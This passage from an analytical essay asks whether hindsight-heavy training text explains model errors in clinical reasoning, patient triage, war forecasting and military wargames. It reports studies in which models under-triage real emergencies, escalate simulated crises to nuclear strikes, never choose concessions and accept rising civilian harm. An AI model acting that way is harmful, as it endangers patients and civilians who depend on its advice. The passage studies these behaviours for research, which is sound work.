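Outcome anchoring would produce the opposite error, because an agent that expected a new case to end like an old one would change its mind too little when a fact didn't fit. The results are therefore poor evidence for anchoring, but they fit another part of the argument about hindsight. When writing up a finished case, an author usually includes a detail because it turned out to matter. A reader who has seen only finished cases could reasonably learn that every detail matters, and would then overreact to the knee injury.

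*ER-Reason* runs a similar test using facts about real emergency patients. Mehandru and colleagues had emergency doctors use hospital notes to write 194 cases, each with three to five competing diagnoses. After each new fact, the model rates its effect on the diagnoses. When the doctors' rating is +2, the scoring penalizes an answer of −2 four times as much as an answer of +1. The researchers have since tested later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

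Two emergency doctors who independently rated how much each fact mattered gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, but their final rankings of the diagnoses agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.77. A model that exaggerates the importance of individual facts may likewise rank the diagnoses sensibly, at least once it has enough facts. The exaggeration is more dangerous at minute 12, when someone has to act and there may be only one or two facts to go on.

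Large changes of mind can be justified. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models gathered information about a patient as if in an oral exam. Models whose confidence shifted more in either direction as they learned more also tended to improve more in accuracy. Much of the new information there was presumably worth reacting to, whereas script concordance tests deliberately include facts that are not. The models were also worse at ordering relevant tests than at choosing which parts of the clinical picture to review, which is some evidence for the third version of the claim, that models gather too little information.

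### Familiar words in unusual cases

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests models for errors that come from following a familiar pattern too rigidly, a tendency psychologists call the Einstellung effect. The researchers wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which the wording suggests a standard answer but a detail rules it out.

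In one question, the patient takes a blood thinner, which normally raises concern about bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain, so such a bleed is impossible. In another, the familiar response is to repeat a doubtful blood pressure reading, and o1 proposed doing so on the patient's forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. Fifty-three of the questions included an option to seek more information.

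Five doctors averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Each model answered every question 15 times, and agreement between its answers served as a measure of its confidence. By this measure the models were overconfident, because they often repeated the same wrong answer. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident.

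On the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, the doctors averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of them and consistently wrong on eight, so even on a test designed to expose models' mistakes, the weaknesses of models and doctors only partly overlapped.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues suggest that models make these mistakes because training rewards them for predicting common sequences of words. Text about blood thinners often mentions bleeding, so the model continues the pattern. The researchers warn that such inflexibility could be harmful in an outbreak of a new disease. Of these medical studies, theirs comes closest to attributing the mistakes to the training text, but they didn't vary that text. They acknowledge that they have not yet formally established that their questions measure the Einstellung effect.

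Even if their explanation is right, it isn't evidence that hindsight in the training text is to blame. Blood thinners can cause bleeding in the brain, and a nurse's note written 12 minutes into an emergency would link the two just as a finished case report does. A model trained only on records written during emergencies would therefore learn the same pattern. Those records rarely describe a patient without a brain, while case reports are more likely to because they favor unusual patients.

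### Sending patients home too soon

A chatbot that gives advice to patients has to decide how urgent a problem is, often from a short description. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. According to Mehandru and colleagues, it advised people with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. They also cite a critic who argued that the study's exam-style questions were unlike how people use such chatbots.

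If people mostly write up warnings that preceded a disaster, a model trained on those cases should treat too many complaints as emergencies. ChatGPT Health treated too few as emergencies, which is worrying but doesn't fit that prediction. OpenEvidence, a similar service for doctors, erred on the side of caution, and so did the triage system in Hong Kong before Wong and Wong gave it guidelines and past cases. Makers can change how cautious such services are through instructions and later training, so these errors are weak evidence about the effect of the original training text.

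### Can anyone trace these errors to the training text?

These studies can't show whether hindsight-heavy text caused the models' errors, because they all tested finished models and none compared models trained on different kinds of accounts. The errors have several other plausible causes.

Exam questions may be the strongest alternative to case histories as an explanation for why models overreact to irrelevant facts. Developers and researchers have long used medical exams to measure models, and practice questions are common online. Like a finished case, an exam question usually contains the clues it needs and has one right answer, so a model could learn to overreact from these questions without reading any case histories. Exam questions could loosely be called retrospective, since their writers know the answer in advance, but removing case reports from the training text would leave their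 influence in place.

Post-training is another possible cause. *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, ICT&health's account of McCoy's work, reports that some methods of making models more helpful increased their overconfidence. Research on calibration in other fields suggests that rewarding a model only for the right final answer could also teach it to commit early. On the script concordance test, the scores of o3 and o1-preview differed by almost ten points, even though both are reasoning models from the same company and their training text probably overlaps a great deal.

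Test format can add to the problem. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search, and they note that access to guidelines and other tools might improve results in practice. A model that can't examine a patient, order a scan or request more information has only the information the researcher supplies.

In the vignette study, early lists were the weakest point for models across companies and generations. We would expect this if the models all learned a bad habit from the same public text. But they also all faced the same strict scoring and were probably trained in similar ways, either of which could explain the shared weakness.

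Medicine may still be the best field for testing whether hindsight-heavy text impairs models, because hospitals routinely keep paired accounts of the same event. A triage note records what a nurse knew when the patient arrived, and a discharge summary describes the same visit after doctors have reached a diagnosis. With suitable privacy protections, researchers could train one copy of an open model further on triage notes and another on discharge summaries from the same visits, then give both copies the same later training. They could test both on new patients at triage, scoring the probability each model assigns to each diagnosis and letting the models choose which tests to request.

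The triage copy would also need training on how cases turned out, or it would have too little medical knowledge for a fair comparison. Researchers could give both copies the final diagnosis as a separate label, so that only the account of the visit differed. The original model would already have been trained on many finished cases, so the experiment could only show whether adding more makes performance worse. The experiment should include patients who went home as well as those who were admitted, since a copy that treats every detail as a clue would probably do most of its harm to people with nothing seriously wrong.

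## How do models judge a war while it is still unfolding?

The 2026 war in the Middle East began after the training cutoffs of the models tested on it, so their training data didn't cover it. The results give little support to outcome anchoring. The models mostly predicted that the war would widen, as it did, and didn't predict that it would follow the same course as a short war with Iran eight months earlier. In other studies, models handled missing and conflicting reports badly, and escalated readily when acting for a state instead of analyzing one. But retrospective text is seldom the best explanation for these failures.

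### Eleven moments in eight days

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* covers the period from February 27, 2026, the day before American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, to March 6. For each of 11 moments, the researchers gave five models the news that 12 outlets had published by then. The pool grew from 158 to 1,787 articles, and the researchers dropped the oldest articles when the text became too long. The models answered 42 checkable questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate, and gave a probability each time.

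The score is 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% earns 0.50.

| Subject of the questions | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
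| Economic effects | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Leaders and political signals | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

This score isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the plain gap instead of its square, and it rewards exaggeration. GPT-5.4's low total is partly due to its more moderate forecasts. For example, it gave Iranian retaliation 80%, while Claude gave it 95%. But GPT-5.4 still does worse than Gemini when the answers are converted to Brier scores, where lower is better. GPT-5.4 gets about 0.17 and Gemini 0.12, while always answering 50% would give 0.25.

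The models did best on economic effects, probably because damage to shipping and gas plants affects prices in fairly predictable ways. They scored lower on political questions. Missing information seems enough to explain this, since a new leader's intentions are hard for anyone outside the government to know, but no human forecasters answered the same questions for comparison.

Many of the questions were about whether the conflict would spread, continue or do more damage, and it often did. A forecaster who always expected the worst would probably have scored well too. The models did worst on a question about whether Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments after the Natanz nuclear site was damaged. They put the chance at 82% on average, but Iran had not withdrawn by mid-March. They also put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used at 9% on average. No country has used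 them in war since 1945.

The wording of the questions explains these high figures at least as well as training mostly on text about crises that got worse would. Neither question had a deadline, so a model's answer could reasonably have covered the whole war and its aftermath, while the researchers checked the outcomes after a few weeks at most.

### Did the models expect a repeat of June 2025?

In June 2025, Israel and the United States fought a 12-day war with Iran. It stayed fairly contained, and Iran responded to the American strikes with a missile attack on a base in Qatar, which it announced in advance to limit casualties. A model that anchored on this outcome would have predicted another short exchange in 2026.

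When the strikes began, the five models put the chance of a broader military campaign at 65% to 85%. After Iran struck back, they gave only an 18% to 30% chance that its retaliation would remain symbolic. These probabilities show no sign that the models expected a repeat of June 2025, and several wrote that it was a poor guide. Claude, for instance, wrote that Iran's leaders had lost their fear of total war by surviving the first one.

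However, Claude had found that argument in the news. In another answer from the same moment, it credited the point to an analysis by Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine. So the models may not have noticed the flaw in the comparison with June by themselves. Commentators had already questioned it, and the models adopted their view. This supports the view that live information corrects wrong expectations, but it doesn't show what the models would have done with the facts alone. The news also covered the June war itself, so the test is more about a precedent in the prompt than one learned in training.

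Later information also appears to have leaked into one of Claude's answers. In its answer about retaliation, dated February 28, Claude wrote that Iran had a new supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on March 3. It also mentioned Iranian missile strikes from the next moment on the timeline. Some articles may have included later updates. The other four models also expected Iran to retaliate, and their answers to the same question contain no such later information.

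The models were more optimistic about how the war would end. The researchers summarized the models' forecasts of when the fighting would ease or a ceasefire would take shape, though the exact milestone varied.

| Model | February 27–28 | March 1–3 | March 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1–4 weeks | 1–3 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–8 weeks | 3–8 weeks | 6–12 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 2–4 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
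| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | 2–6 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 weeks |

Before the first strikes, all five models described a fairly quick diplomatic settlement as the most likely outcome. That was not unreasonable on the evidence they had, since Omani mediators were reporting "significant progress" in talks between the two governments, and further technical talks were due in Vienna. Most of the models' early ranges for the war's length also extend well beyond the 12 days of the June war, so they weren't simply repeating that figure. When the study appeared on March 18, the war was 18 days old and ongoing, which ruled out only the shortest forecasts.

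The wording of the question probably encouraged optimism, since requesting "the most probable pathway to de-escalation or resolution" and a realistic timeline presupposes that such a pathway exists. At the same moment, the same models put the chance of American strikes at 75% to 90%. GPT-5.4 gave strikes a 75% chance, but also gave a 60% chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy before military action. Those figures are hard to reconcile and suggest that each answer was biased towards whatever outcome the question described.

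Retrospective text is a weak explanation for this early optimism. Historians write more about crises that became wars than about those that didn't, so a model that had learned this imbalance should have been too pessimistic. Yet none of the five models predicted a world war at any of the 11 moments, despite the large amount of writing about the summer of 1914.

### Revising a forecast as news arrives

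As the table shows, Claude and Gemini pushed back their predicted end dates as the war spread, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed its own. The explanations changed more than the dates. Early answers described a negotiated deal, and later answers described both sides stopping because they were running short of money and missiles.

It is easier to judge whether such revisions are large enough by comparing them with those of human forecasters. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) matched Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs. Six small models, three of them trained to reason at length, made one forecast without the news and one with it. The researchers compared each change with the change in the average Metaculus forecast over the same period.

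The models revised their forecasts too little. Their revisions matched the direction of the crowd's (up, down or none) in only 22% to 35% of cases, about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, so part of the problem was turning a judgment into a number.

The design probably exaggerates the problem. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest change they could express was about ten percentage points, while a crowd's average can move by a single point. The news items were only headlines, chosen automatically for their similarity to a Metaculus comment, and some may not have been what moved the crowd.

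The two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd less often when given all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item. They more often predicted an increase when the crowd's forecast had not changed. This looks more like difficulty weighing several reports together than failure to update an old expectation.

Outcome anchoring would produce small revisions, since an agent anchored to an old ending will discount news that doesn't fit it. But post-training made a clear difference. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model matched the crowd's direction in 35% of cases, compared with 26% for a model from the same family without that training. All six models were far smaller than the ones companies now deploy, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

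Neither study tested an agent that remembers its own earlier forecast. In both, the researchers started the model afresh for each answer and compared the answers afterwards. An agent running for a week would see its first assessment and might mistake it for evidence, the error that Ortega and colleagues described. It could then revise that assessment even less than these results suggest.

### When reports are missing or disagree

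In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models plan with poor information. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised, and told nine models to draft a plan as the commander. Three AI judges used experts' checklists to score each plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of the commander's own troops.

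The researchers then deleted a growing share of each scenario's sentences. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.82 with 20% missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Its score fell further, to 0.48, when the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical details with contradictory claims from seemingly credible sources.

Much of this drop was unavoidable, because a plan can't give priority to a target that the scenario no longer mentions. No human commanders took the test, so the drop can't be compared with theirs. The way the models failed is more informative than the size of the drop. With large gaps in the text, they often reduced the problem to whatever remained, such as a comparison of troop numbers. When two reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. They didn't consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification.

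Hindsight-heavy text could teach this habit. Histories usually identify which report proved right, so readers seldom have to act on an unresolved contradiction. The ticket shop's postmortem even leaves out the payment provider's misleading status page.

But the test also encouraged the habit. The prompt required a detailed plan, and the checklist for decision quality gave no points for expressing doubt or asking which report was true. A model that stopped to ask would probably have scored worse than one that guessed. Post-training can produce similar behavior. For example, the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested usually trusted a planted false article. Prompt design and post-training explain the habit at least as well as retrospective text does.

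Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 on wars between states, 0.81 on insurgencies and 0.75 on conflicts that mix open and covert methods. Li and colleagues think this is because the training text contains more about conventional wars and formal military doctrine. That is plausible, but irregular wars may be harder to plan for, since it is often unclear who is a combatant. Even if the researchers are right, the cause would be which wars people write about rather than hindsight, and logs written during wars would probably be just as unbalanced.

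### Does writing about war make models escalate?

An analyst predicts what will probably happen, but someone who acts for a state also has to choose what to do, so a bad choice can come from their goal as well as from a wrong belief. Researchers study such choices in wargames, which are simulated conflicts where each player acts as a state or a commander.

The best-known suggestion that training text makes models aggressive comes from an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In it, eight copies of a model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate, even when the game began without a conflict.

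Rivera and colleagues suggested that models may lean towards escalation because they learn from the international relations literature, which focuses more on how countries escalate conflicts than on how they de-escalate them. They added that this hypothesis needed testing.

Their own results offer some indirect support. Most of the models had post-training to make them safer and more helpful, but GPT-4-Base did not. In games that began peacefully, about 7% of its actions were nuclear, compared with 0.2% for GPT-3.5 and none for the finished GPT-4. Models may therefore pick up violent tendencies from raw text, and later training may suppress them. But GPT-4-Base also followed instructions less reliably, and it received less of the game's history because it could take in less text. It also once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it," which does not sound like scholarship.

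The comparison shows the effect of post-training more clearly, since the finished model behaved very differently from the base model. The games also gave some countries opposing aims, such as changing the world order, which made conflict likely whatever the models had been trained on.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the problem it describes is the mix of crises in the training text, not hindsight. An account of a crisis that diplomats defused is as retrospective as an account of one that led to war. Researchers could test the hypothesis by further training one copy of an open model on histories of crises that escalated and another on histories of crises that subsided, then having both play the same wargames. The 2026 wargames add useful evidence, but none of them varies the training text.

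### The same models under a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Actions ranged from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, where the median of its highest levels was 175, which is nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Its training text was the same in both, so the scenario must explain the change. The deadline may not be the only reason, because the scenarios also differed in other ways.

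In each turn, the models predicted the opponent's next move before choosing their own, which lets us compare their judgment with their actions. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, the smallest error of the three models. It won all six of those games by escalating steadily, usually up to the threat of a strategic strike. Because Claude predicted its opponents' moves well, its aggression is better explained by an effort to win than by misjudgment.

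Under a deadline, the predictions sometimes failed badly. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out and predicted that it would hold back again. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign in one game and only a final nuclear warning in the other. The simulation's random accidents turned both choices into all-out nuclear war, so the outcomes make Gemini's predictions look worse than they were. Even so, the mistake closely resembles outcome anchoring, because Gemini expected the last turn to go like the earlier ones, though it had learned that pattern during the game rather than from histories. An agent can evidently anchor on a few hours of recent experience, and better training text would not prevent that.

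No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make models better at escalating than at giving way, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The models are unlikely to have been imitating famous crises, because the best-documented nuclear crisis, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, ended with concessions from both sides.

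Models can also become less restrained as a simulated crisis goes on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models and found that the civilian harm they accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, on the paper's index. Each turn builds on the violence of earlier turns, which could cause such a rise regardless of what text the models were trained on.

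### What a country's name or a language brings to mind

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a state in 151 scenarios, with no game to win. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. When asked whether the state should acquire nuclear weapons, every model advised against it in at least 99% of its answers. So if the training text pushes models towards escalation, the effect is far from general.

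The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. In crises that differed only in the country's name, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The models must therefore have been using something they had learned about each country. A name, like the dates in Jia's experiment, can bring up many associations. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and that they can't tell whether the difference comes from the training text or from post-training.

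The researchers also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. In the Middle East study, each model answered each question only once, so repeat runs might have given different answers, although the study used a setting that makes answers less random.

An experiment with languages provides the most direct evidence that learned associations can change a decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear power that was about to win a contest against a rival unable to strike back. A nuclear launch was unnecessary but would guarantee victory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the prompt was in English but specified the reasoning language, the model chose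 to launch in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons to their victims more closely than English writing does. Japanese has everyday words, for example, for pianos and streetcars that survived the atomic bombings. But he could not inspect the models' training text, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Post-training may also differ between languages. The effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, and telling Claude to write out an analysis in English was alone enough to raise its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

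If his explanation is right, though, it complicates the case against retrospective text. Much of the Japanese writing about the bombings comes from people who knew what the weapons had done, and training on it seems to have made the model more careful.
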